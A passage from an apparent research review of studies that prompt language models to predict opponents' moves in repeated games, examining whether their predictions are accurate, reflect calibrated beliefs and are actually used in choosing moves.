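| GPT-5, plain | 26.6 | 53% | 34% | 53% |
| People | about 27 | 55% | 34% | 46% |

All three models earned much more with SCoT, and GPT-4.1 matched the human players. The effect sizes are very large, between 5.3 and 6.3 standard deviations, partly because copies of one model given the same prompt barely differ from each other. Testing fifty copies of GPT-4.1 gives strong evidence about that model but little about language models in general.

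### Earning more with predictions no better than chance

Sohail and colleagues credit the gains to better prediction of the employer, but their accuracy figures support this for only one model. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move better than chance, and DeepSeek's accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. Gemini's accuracy was significantly worse than chance, even though its payoff rose by more than half.

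The payoff table explains most of the puzzle. An employee wins by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't. If the employee always gives the best response to its prediction, it wins exactly when the prediction is right, so its average payoff is 50 cents times its accuracy. Payoffs of 22.4, 25.1 and 27.8 cents therefore correspond to accuracies of 45%, 50% and 56%. This matches the pattern Sohail and colleagues report, with accuracy below chance, at chance and above chance.

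The plain models' choices can be scored in the same way, since shirking implies a prediction that the employer won't inspect. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round and was right 36% of the time, because the employer had learned to inspect. Gemini's implicit predictions were right only 28% of the time. With SCoT, its accuracy rose to 45%, which is still worse than a coin flip.

An employee who works or shirks at random with equal odds wins half the rounds whatever the employer does, and earns 25 cents on average. DeepSeek with SCoT earned 25.1 cents, so its whole gain could have come from playing at random. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 cents with SCoT. Random play would have gained it 6.5 cents, and only the other 2.8 required knowing something about the employer. Gemini with SCoT still earned less than it would have by playing at random.

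(One might think that Gemini should simply have done the opposite of what its predictions recommended, and won 55% of the time. But the employer was responding to Gemini's actual choices, and would have responded differently to the opposite ones.)

### Who worked out the reply

It matters here whether the model chose its own response to the prediction. Sohail and colleagues describe this step in two ways. In their methods section, the model predicts the employer's choice "before making their choice", which suggests that it made both decisions. In the caption to their diagram of the experiment, the model predicts instead of choosing, and the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice", which sounds as if code made the selection.

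The payoffs are consistent with either reading, since a player would earn about this much by choosing the best response to its prediction nearly every time. If the models chose the best response themselves, the experiment is good evidence that they could carry out both steps of the prompt. If the program chose it for them, the SCoT condition tested only their forecasts. Other experiments, discussed later, are needed to separate the two steps.

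### Other explanations for the gain

One explanation is being harder to exploit, more specifically by switching often between working and shirking. Across the experiment's eight groups, those that switched more often earned more (a correlation of 0.74, though with only eight points the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95). Switching helps against this employer because after you shirk, it expects more shirking and becomes more likely to inspect, so working is the better choice next time. The reverse holds after you work.

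*Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to study people with brain damage, and treats alternation as a sign that a player is thinking about how their choices influence the employer. Among the 122 participants, those who relied more on this kind of influence earned more (a correlation of 0.52).

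A player's switching rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance, which depends on how often the player works. A player who worked in 47% of rounds, choosing independently each time, would switch in about 50% of them. GPT-4.1 with SCoT switched in 70%, so it was either alternating on purpose or following predictions that made it alternate. DeepSeek with SCoT switched in 39% of rounds, compared with 48% expected by chance, and Gemini with SCoT switched in 22%, compared with 36%. These two models no longer shirked in every round, but they still tended to repeat their last move, which this employer punishes. Switching and prediction are not really competing explanations for GPT-4.1, because a player that correctly expects the employer to react to its last move will switch often.

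A more serious rival explanation is that the prediction prompt changes the question. The plain prompt asks the model to choose between WORK and SHIRK, and DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 almost always answered SHIRK, even when the recent history was full of inspections. GPT-4 similarly kept choosing its favourite letter in the Battle of the Sexes. The prediction prompt asks about the employer and uses different words for the answers. A model strongly biased towards one answer to the first question may be less biased, or biased differently, when it answers the second. Its choices would then vary more even if it had learned nothing about the employer, and in this game more varied choices alone add several cents a round.

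SCoT also gives the model an extra answer to compute. This seems less likely to explain much, since the program accepted only the listed options and the prediction adds just one short answer. But Sohail and colleagues had no condition that would rule it out. Asking the model an irrelevant question before each choice would add computation without a prediction. Researchers could also rename WORK and SHIRK, or replace each prediction with a coin toss without changing the rest of the procedure. If DeepSeek also earned 25 cents in that last condition, its predictions were not contributing to its earnings.

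The paper's cognitive modelling doesn't show that SCoT made the models reason in a more sophisticated way. With SCoT, the learning rule that best fitted DeepSeek's choices changed from reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has been rewarded, to fictitious play. For GPT-4.1 it changed from reinforcement learning to influence play. But when Sohail and colleagues used the fitted reinforcement learner to simulate plain DeepSeek, it chose to work in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek itself did so in 1%, so even the best-fitting rule described plain DeepSeek badly. The rules fitted the SCoT groups much better, but a good fit doesn't show that the choices came from better reasoning. Influence play was also the best fit for Gemini, whose predictions were worse than chance.

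### Rock-paper-scissors

The benefit mostly disappeared in Sohail and colleagues' other game, rock-paper-scissors. They had DeepSeek play 40-round games with and without SCoT, and GPT-5 play without it. A win scored 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. They replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z because language models favour some of the usual names.

The opponents were algorithms at three levels of reasoning. A level-0 opponent bases its moves on its own past moves, a level-1 opponent tries to beat a level-0 player, and a level-2 opponent tries to beat a level-1 player. Each copy of a model played one opponent, while each human participant played all three.

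SCoT did not significantly change DeepSeek's average score, but it made the score depend less on the opponent's level. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.23 points a round for each extra level of the opponent with the plain prompt, and by 0.12 with SCoT. If the averages are the same, SCoT must have helped against the strongest opponent and hurt against the weakest, by roughly 0.12 points a round in each case.

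In the modelling, plain DeepSeek's choices best fitted a rule in which the player keeps revising its estimate of the opponent's level. With SCoT, the best fit was fictitious play, which does not use the opponent's level. Unexpectedly, the prompt seems to have made DeepSeek less sophisticated in this game, although it seemed to make models more sophisticated in the inspection game. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be too vague for smaller models in this game.

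The structure of the games offers another explanation. In the inspection game, either mistake costs 50 cents, so an employee loses nothing by treating the most likely move as certain. In rock-paper-scissors, the most likely move may have a probability well under half, so choosing the move that beats it can be a mistake. A model could also have been stuck on one option in the inspection game and gained a lot just by switching more often. If plain DeepSeek was already varying its choices among the three neutral letters in rock-paper-scissors, asking it for a prediction would help less. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it tested SCoT on only one model, since Sohail and colleagues left out Gemini for technical reasons and GPT-4.1 because of the cost.

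### Models that already reason before answering

Sohail and colleagues did not give GPT-5 SCoT because it already writes out reasoning before it answers. In the inspection game, it earned 26.6 cents, close to what people earned and a little less than GPT-4.1 with SCoT. In rock-paper-scissors, it outscored people and both versions of DeepSeek at every level, and it was the only player whose score rose as the opponents became more sophisticated.

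GPT-5 is a different model from the others and ran at temperature 1 rather than 0, so the comparison can't show that reasoning has the same effect as the prompt. Randomness alone helps against an employer that exploits predictable employees. GPT-5's success against the different levels in rock-paper-scissors is harder to attribute to randomness, because a player who chooses at random breaks even against all of them.

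*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) also supports the idea that reasoning helps in games, though it too compares models rather than prompts. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3-mini did clearly better than DeepSeek V2.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o in most games. Small models trained on R1's outputs could also outperform much larger ones.

A reasoning model may already predict its opponent's move without being asked. If so, SCoT would mostly repeat that step, and it could even do harm by replacing long reasoning about several possibilities with a single predicted move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* uses a method that could help test this. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway through a Prisoner's Dilemma round, then ask separately what it expects its opponent to do and what it would do itself. But their prompt tells the model from the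 start to think about the opponent's likely move, so the experiment can't show whether the model would do so unprompted.

The missing comparison is a test of GPT-5 or a later reasoning model against the employer in Sohail and colleagues' experiment, using both prompts at the same temperature and with the same amount of reasoning. An increase in payoff would be more convincing if the model also predicted the employer's moves with more than 50% accuracy, the rate expected from a coin flip.

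## Whether a model's stated prediction reflects a belief

Kang's operator starts from a belief q, but an experimenter who runs SCoT sees only the letter the model predicts. To estimate the belief behind that letter, the experimenter can read the probabilities the model computes for J and F just before it outputs its prediction, ask for the prediction many times and count the letters, or ask the model to state the probability that its partner will choose J.

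If the model answers with a single token, at temperature 1 and without reasoning first, the token probabilities and the counts must agree, because each letter is drawn from those probabilities. Changing the temperature makes them differ. Reasoning first does too, because the final token probabilities then depend on what the model has just written. A probability stated by the model need not match either, because it is the answer to a different question.

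### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, its answer switched to B, so the instruction did affect its output. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

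The token probabilities were as lopsided as the counts. Across the distributions tested, the gap between the top two answers' scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 makes one answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. Reducing that gap to a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Describing a distribution is easy when the prompt contains the numbers. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 opinion-survey questions, in which GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. The distributions it described had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the real answers, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people. The stated probabilities therefore contained information that the individual answers had lost.

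*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in eight models. When asked to print 1 with probability 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro printed 1 twice in 100 calls. In another task, models had to work out the probability from a tally, much as a player might from a partner's past moves. In this task, a fragment of genetic material fits genes A and B equally well, and earlier fragments have matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times. All five models tested concluded that they should answer A 40% of the time, but then almost always answered B. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports a similar gap for Llama 3.1 70B, which could recognise a coin's bias from a series of flips but could not produce flips with that bias.

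Newer models are no better at this without help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026; not the Foster who worked on calibration) tested six of them. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models could reason, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier option, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. A tool that returned random numbers cut the average error to 3 points or less for every model.

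The collapse isn't always complete. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gave the likelier answer to a 70/30 request in 77% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time.

These experiments mostly prompted models for a random choice, whereas SCoT prompts them for a prediction. The most accurate single prediction is the likelier move, so a model that always gives that move does what Kang's operator requires, even at temperature 1. But counting repeated answers may then not recover the model's belief. A model that would state a 60% chance of Stag might predict Stag in all 25 runs. A program that averaged those runs would put the chance of Stag at 100% and choose Stag, when the best response to a 60% chance is Hare. Asking the model for the probability is likely to work better.

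Asking a model for many predictions in one reply gives the right proportions, but the predictions are not independent draws. When Jang and colleagues asked for lists of 20 answers, the responses all listed them in almost the same order.

### The case for posterior sampling

There is good reason to expect a model's answer to be a sample from its belief. A language model learns by predicting the next word in many kinds of text, so it has to infer which kind it has been given. Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that, in simplified settings, this amounts to Bayesian inference. The next-word probabilities are then an average of the predictions for each possible kind of text, weighted by how plausible that kind is given the words so far.

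If the possibilities are an opponent's strategies, the probability of J is an average over those strategies. Drawing a letter from this average gives the same distribution as drawing a strategy and then drawing that strategy's next move. At temperature 1, such a model would be a posterior sampler even if no one designed it to be.

Kang cites Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) for the claim that language models naturally implement posterior sampling, but their paper, *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, shows only that a model can help carry out posterior sampling when a program lays out the steps. They implement a known posterior-sampling algorithm using separate model calls to update a description of what the agent knows, draw a hypothesis from it, and choose an action that suits the hypothesis. This doesn't show that a model carries out posterior sampling whenever it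 outputs a letter.

Kang also cites experiments in which models' choices look noisy and depart from maximising expected utility. Noise alone is weak evidence for posterior sampling, because the choice frequencies would also have to match the model's beliefs.

Xie and colleagues' argument concerns training to predict text, but chat models are then trained to follow instructions, and they seem to lose much of their ability to sample at that stage. In the OLMo-2 models, Jang and colleagues found that the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three stages. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.20 to 0.54 after instruction training, but was 0.17 after extra training on code without instructions. The original models already missed some of the targets badly.

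### Updating on a history

A belief should also change in the right way as new moves come in. One test uses the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely the Bayesian thinks each one is. If you could already tell that your forecast was going to rise, you should have raised it already. Suppose you start out thinking that every rate of choosing J is equally likely, and your partner chooses J in round 1. You now expect J with probability 2/3. Another J would raise this to 3/4, and an F would lower it to 1/2. The weighted average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which matches your current forecast.

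Falck, Wang and Holmes applied this test to language models in 2024, using artificial tasks such as coin flips. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck and colleagues found violations and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. Kang nevertheless lists their paper among those that found that models behave as Bayesian learners.

Kim and colleagues had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one reply. Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. A Bayesian's average would stay level throughout, but a model can have a level average without being Bayesian. Accuracy on commonsense questions also fell, from 78% when the model answered directly to 50% when Kim and colleagues used the long run of answers. The model saw only its own answers during the run,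 so the experiment tests whether its beliefs are consistent, not whether it learns from an opponent.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a version of the test that would be easy to add to a game. The experimenter checks whether a model's stated belief can be used to predict how that belief will change, which would not be possible if the model were a Bayesian.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found more support for Kang's assumption in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed small models a series of flips and read the token probabilities for the next one. The models began with a bias towards heads, then updated in roughly the right direction. Their updates fitted Bayes' rule best if each flip counted for only a fraction γ as much as the flip after it. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models, and was 0.47 for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1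 8B. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues, which found that models show an understanding of probability but struggle to sample accurately from distributions.

When γ is below 0.5, as it was for four of the eight models, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If such a model had no initial bias and always gave its most likely prediction, it would predict that the partner repeats its last move. Against a partner who plays Stag at random 60% of the time, it would predict Stag in about 60% of rounds. Those totals would make it look like a posterior sampler, even though it would always make the same prediction from the same history.

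Discounting old evidence can be reasonable. The coin in this experiment changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought such a change possible would also give more weight to recent flips. A discounted tally can't explain everything models do with a history. For example, GPT-4 learned to predict a partner who alternated moves.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three larger models using actual game histories. They asked each model about its opponent and also trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's statements. For the opponent's strategy, though, a similar formula trained directly on the visible moves did nearly as well, so this result may show little more than that the model's internal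 activity contains a count of those moves.

They also compared the change in beliefs after each move with the change Bayes' rule would give. For the beliefs read by the probe, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama 3.1 70B's updates started at about the right size and later became too small, but Gupta and colleagues' models gave the latest evidence too much weight for a coin whose bias stayed the same. The two studies used different models and measured beliefs about different things, so it is unclear which error to expect in a SCoT prediction.

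With a reasoning model, the estimate also depends on when the experimenter takes it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* asked a 14-billion-parameter model to identify its opponent's strategy at successive points in its reasoning. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last move, the model ended almost half the rounds with the wrong answer. In 95% of those rounds, it had given the right answer earlier. A common mistake was mistaking tit-for-tat for a player who always defects. It may not matter for SCoT, because after a round of mutual defection both strategies defect next.

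### Whether GPT-4o has one model of another person

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities as predictions of what a person would do. In their first task, Jason stands next to a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. They told GPT-4o what Jason likes, what he thinks each container holds and what it really holds, then asked which one he will open. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's probabilities matched a rule that accounts for Jason's desires, his beliefs and the effort of walking better than they matched rules that left out one or more of these.

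The second task has the same structure but replaces the fruit with film genres. A person at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. If GPT-4o used one general model of how people act, its predictions should have correlated strongly across the two tasks, but the correlation was only 0.48. The correlation was 0.18 for preferences inferred from the person's actions and 0.78 for inferred beliefs.

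A coherent model should also be able to infer beliefs and desires from actions, as well as predict actions from beliefs and desires. If you know how likely Jason is to open the basket under each combination of beliefs and desires, you can use Bayes' rule to infer what he believes and wants when he opens it. GPT-4o's direct answers about Jason's mind did not match the inferences implied by its own predictions. It also fell short on an easier test, which required only that it predict the action it had seen from the beliefs and desires it had inferred.

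The correlation of 0.48 probably overstates how much the predictions differ. The nearer option is the sensible prediction in 85% of cases. If GPT-4o gave all-or-nothing answers and chose the nearer option that often in both tasks, this correlation would mean that its answers agreed in about 87% of cases, compared with 75% by chance. The tasks also differ in a way that could justify different predictions, since someone might cross a room for an orange but not wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. The failure to reason consistently in both directions is harder to dismiss, although the study tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

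Kang's operator can work without a coherent model of other minds, because q can be any rule that turns a history into probabilities. But the study gives a reason to doubt that a model that predicts well in a game will still predict well when the same game is presented with a different story.

### Letters and their order

A one-token prediction can also depend on the letters that label the moves. Suppose a model's bias toward printing J adds b to the log-odds of J, the logarithm of the ratio of J's probability to F's. At temperature 0, the model then prints J whenever its belief q(J) is above 1/(1 + e^b), instead of above 0.5. With b = 1, the threshold is about 0.27.

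Such a bias can help by accident. With b = 0.36, the threshold is 0.41, which is where player 1 in the Battle of the Sexes should switch to J. Player 2 should switch at 0.59, so the same bias makes that player's choices worse.

Foster measured how often models chose the same action when it was labelled with different letters. The models were choosing their own actions, not predicting an opponent's, but the results show how much a label can affect a one-token answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J rather than F, the letters Akata and colleagues used. Nemotron 3.5 chose an action 48 points more often when it was labelled Z rather than W. Sobotka and colleagues found a preference for the letter A regardless of its place in the list.

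When models used reasoning, the order of the options mattered mainly if they had no other reason to choose. In a version of matching pennies with equal stakes, all six models chose the first option listed at least 96% of the time. Yang and Zhang found something similar when they asked for choices with specified probabilities. At 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured some words, such as "sun" over "moon". It stopped choosing those words when their requested probability was lowered to 49%.

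In round 1, SCoT players have no history to predict from, so their options are close to tied. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 with SCoT opened with J both as player 1 and as player 2. As player 1, it would have opened with F if it had expected its partner to choose the partner's favourite. A letter or order bias could explain why it chose J.

An experimenter can cancel a constant bias towards one letter by asking again with the letters swapped and averaging the log-odds for each move. Varying the prompt also recovers some of the missing uncertainty. When Jang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt, the distance between simulated and real survey answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the spacing and punctuation had no effect.

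### Which of the operator's assumptions hold

The assumption that the printed letter is the most probable option under q is most plausible for reasoning models when there are two options and the history clearly favours one. A model may then behave almost deterministically even with its temperature fixed at 1. Kang's Theorem 5.11 still wouldn't apply, because it requires players who never randomise.

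In rock-paper-scissors, which has three options, a model may not predict the opponent's most likely move even when it has the correct probabilities. Yang and Zhang asked five models to print 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The share of 0s ranged from none to all, depending on the model.

For most of the models tested, the letter is not a random draw from q unless a program does the drawing. This affects Kang's PS-BR prompt, which asks the model to sample one strategy according to its weights, because the model may return the highest-weighted strategy instead. In the stag hunt with a 60/40 belief, that raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.60 points a round. It matters less in the long run, because under Kang's learning conditions for PS-BR the highest-weighted strategy will eventually be equivalent to the true one.

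Whether the assumption that q follows the history holds depends on the partner. Under the discounting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted, a model with any of the eight values of γ would, within about eight rounds, correctly predict a partner who settles on one move. Against a partner who keeps randomising, its belief would keep changing with the latest results, however long they played.

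## Whether models act on the predictions they make

A correct prediction earns points only if the model uses it to choose the right move in the second step of SCoT. To see how often that happens, an experimenter has to score the predictions and the moves separately. Riemer and colleagues do this in *Position*. They measure literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, as the percentage of that agent's moves a model predicts correctly. They measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent, as regret, which is the number of points a model loses per round compared with the best possible play against the same agent.

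Another test is to compare the model's regret with that of an imaginary player that always plays the best response to the model's predictions. If the model's regret is much higher, it is not making good use of its predictions.

The first partners pick one move at random and repeat it for 100 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, Llama 2 70B predicted such a partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time but still fell short of the best possible score by 0.97 points a round. A player who chose at random would have fallen short by 1 point, and one who played the best response to the model's predictions by only 0.05. Riemer and colleagues also ran RMax, a simple learning algorithm that isn't told the payoffs and keeps a table of what each move has earned. It fell short by 0.08.

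Llama 2 is from 2023 and these results are now history, but the same gap appears in later models.

### Mistral Large 2 in the Battle of the Sexes

The Battle of the Sexes is very easy against a partner who always chooses the same letter. The model is always player 1 and only has to copy that letter.

With SCoT, Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, correctly predicted 95.0% of its partner's moves. A player who trusts a wrong prediction loses 10 points if the partner chose J and 7 if the partner chose F, or 8.5 on average. A player who always made the best response to the model's predictions should therefore lose about 0.42 points a round, the figure *Position* gives, but the model lost 1.72 points a round.

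If the two kinds of partner were equally common, a loss of 1.72 means that the model and its partner chose different letters in between 17% of rounds (if every mismatch was with the partner who chose J) and 25% (if every mismatch was with the other). Wrong predictions can explain at most 5 of those percentage points. So in at least 12% of rounds, the model predicted its partner's letter correctly, received that prediction in the next prompt, and chose the other letter.

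Some of these mistakes may come from sampling, because the program drew the model's answers at random instead of taking the most probable one.

SCoT helped Mistral only a little here. With the plain prompt, Mistral predicted 93.5% of moves correctly but lost 1.96 points a round. It lost 0.50 points a round with a different procedure, in which it first summarised the rules and the history, then thought step by step using only the summary.

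### Plain and social prompts in three games

The table gives the regret per round against partners who repeat one move. In both conditions, the model writes its answer as text.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, plain | 0.88 | 2.52 | 2.37 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SCoT | 0.68 | 2.56 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3 70B, plain | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, SCoT | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
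| Mistral Large 2, plain | 0.18 | 1.96 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large 2, SCoT | 0.13 | 1.72 | 0.59 |
| RMax | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

SCoT reduced regret for all three models in rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it made no clear difference in the Battle of the Sexes, the game Akata and colleagues designed it for.

The improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't come from the content of the predictions, because defecting is the best response to either predicted move. The wording of the prompts may explain it. The plain prompt asks the model which option it chooses, while the social prompt asks which option is "best to choose for you in this round". That wording alone could make a model cooperate less, and cooperating with a partner who never changes only loses points.

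(For the same reason, a player who best responds to its predictions should have zero regret in this game, but *Position* reports 0.24 for the best response to Mistral's predictions. Across the models, the reported losses come to between 2 and 5 points per wrong prediction, which is what a player loses by cooperating. The calculation seems to have counted every wrong prediction as a wrong move.)

A second method of obtaining predictions gave stronger evidence that the models neglected them. The program compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible next move in the history, instead of having the model write an answer. In rock-paper-scissors, this raised Mixtral's prediction accuracy from 59% to 92%, but its regret fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. In the Battle of the Sexes, it raised Llama 3's accuracy from 85% to 89%, but regret more than doubled, from 1.61 to 3.44. If these models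 had been responding to their predictions, better predictions should have led to better play.

### Telling the model what its partner will do

Riemer and colleagues then told Llama 3 its partner's actual next move, so it didn't have to predict it. The model still lost 0.24 points a round in rock-paper-scissors, 1.34 in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.84 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt also told it to maximise its points, the losses fell to 0.15, 0.79 and 0.77. RMax did better in all three games, although it had to learn both the partner's habit and the payoffs by trial and error.

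They also removed parts of the prompt. Without the payoff table, Llama 3 lost only 0.10 in rock-paper-scissors. Without the history it lost 1.28, worse than choosing at random, even though it had the rules and its partner's next move. The model seems to have relied on which moves had won before. Kang's operator assumes that the second step compares the payoffs of the available moves, which this model did badly.

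*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already compared three ways for a model to choose its move, using OpenAI models of that year. The game has two players with two moves each. The opponent has a dominant move, Y, so the model should predict Y and choose its own best response, V. Some models favoured one of the letters, so Fan and colleagues also ran the games with the payoffs of the model's two moves swapped. Each model played 80 games in each condition.

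| | Predicted the opponent correctly | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chooses directly | – | 22 of 80 |
| GPT-3.5, predicts and then chooses | 77 of 80 | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-3.5, told the opponent's move | – | 70 of 80 |
| GPT-4, chooses directly | – | 2 of 80 |
| GPT-4, predicts and then chooses | 79 of 80 | 55 of 80 |
| GPT-4, told the opponent's move | – | 80 of 80 |

Asking GPT-4 to predict its opponent's move helped it a lot. It predicted correctly in nearly all of the games, but still chose the wrong move in about a third of them. When the experimenters gave it the same information, it made no mistakes.

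Fan and colleagues read the failures and found two kinds. GPT-3.5 mostly overlooked its prediction and chose the move with the higher average payoff across the opponent's two moves. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that the wrong move had the higher average, GPT-3.5's success rate after predicting fell from about 60% to about 30%. GPT-4 more often changed its prediction while choosing its own move. Such doubt is sometimes sensible, but the original prediction followed from the opponent's payoffs and was right.

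One suggestion is to present the model's prediction to it as given information. SCoT partly does this, since the program copies the prediction into a new prompt, but the prompt still describes it as the model's own guess. Rewording "you predict that the other player will choose J" as "the other player will choose J" would be easy to test, but it would also make a wrong prediction more harmful.

GPT-4's perfect score is compatible with Llama 3's failures because the tasks were different. Fan and colleagues' games had one round and no history, while Llama 3's prompt included up to 99 earlier rounds.

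### Partners who react

In a second set of experiments, the partner copies the model's last move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, and plays the move that beats it in rock-paper-scissors. Riemer and colleagues call both kinds of partner tit-for-tat. SCoT gave no consistent benefit against them, partly because the models' predictions were less accurate.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results have another cause. With this partner, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round, which earns 8 points in nearly every round. A player who always defects earns 5 in nearly every round, so its regret (the points it loses compared with the best plan) is almost 3 per round. With SCoT, Llama 3's regret was 2.76 and Mistral's was 2.67, so both must have done little better than constant defection. Their regret was similar with the plain prompt (2.77 and 2.58), while Mixtral's rose from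 1.07 with the plain prompt to 1.67 with SCoT.

Yet a player that predicted every move correctly and chose the best response for that round would always defect, so high regret in this game doesn't show that a model failed to act on its predictions. *Position* defines functional theory of mind over all 100 rounds, but the SCoT prompt covers only the current one.

The Battle of the Sexes is a better test of adaptation because choosing J every round is both the best long-run plan and, after the first J, the best response to a correct prediction. Mistral lost 2.02 points a round with SCoT. It lost 0.22 when it thought step by step in a single reply, and 0.03 when the prompt also included three examples of good reasoning. Those examples predict the partner's move and then work out the best response, which is much the same procedure as SCoT but without the split into two calls. Llama 3 did worse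 with the examples, losing 3.07 points a round compared with 1.38 with the plain prompt.

### Models that play better than they predict

A model can also play better than it would by acting on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Against one-move partners in rock-paper-scissors, it lost 0.07 points a round, slightly less than RMax, but predicted 64% of the partner's moves correctly. If it had played the best response to each prediction, it would have lost 0.54 points a round.

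They call this result puzzling. The prediction question may be partly responsible. In the version they print, the model is told which move it has just made and is then asked which option it "did" think the other player chose. That is a confusing way to ask for a forecast, and a model that reasons at length could read a lot into it. Still, this model would have played much worse if it had chosen the best responses to its stated predictions.

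(The same model's reported loss against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4.79 points a round, can't be right under the payoffs in the paper. No sequence of moves does noticeably worse against that partner than constant defection, which loses about 3.)

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar but milder mismatch between models' predictions and actions outside games. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

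Their main test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only one group. If the stated probabilities include all the information the model has about the disease, it should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common in the diagnosed group, the model's decisions reflect information that the probabilities leave out.

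All 16 combinations of model setting and medical task failed this test, mostly by small margins. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with either high or minimal reasoning. A second test checked whether the decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout on one task.

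For SCoT, this means that a strong model's stated belief is a good but incomplete summary of what the model would act on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that capable models' stated probabilities are informative, but that their actions may not fit both the probability and the decision rule in the prompt. Weaker models also change the probability at which they act when the experimenter rewords the same problem.

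A model can also use its belief but fail to maximise the payoffs in the prompt because it is pursuing a different goal. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 paper by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A model that correctly predicts cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then cooperates may be following its own preferences, or it may have misread the payoff table. Its predictions and moves alone aren't enough to tell which.

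### How often people follow their own predictions

People also don't always act on the predictions they state. In a 2002 experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter, participants repeatedly played a game with two moves and no pure-strategy equilibrium. Before each choice, they estimated the probability of each of their opponent's moves and earned money for accuracy. They chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

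Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker reported a lower rate in 2008. Their participants played 14 different games with three moves for each player, and chose the best response to their own stated beliefs in only slightly more than half of the games, compared with the third expected by chance. They seemed to think more about the opponent's incentives when stating a belief than when choosing a move. GPT-4's original failure in the Battle of the Sexes looks similar, since the model identified its partner's pattern only when asked about the partner.

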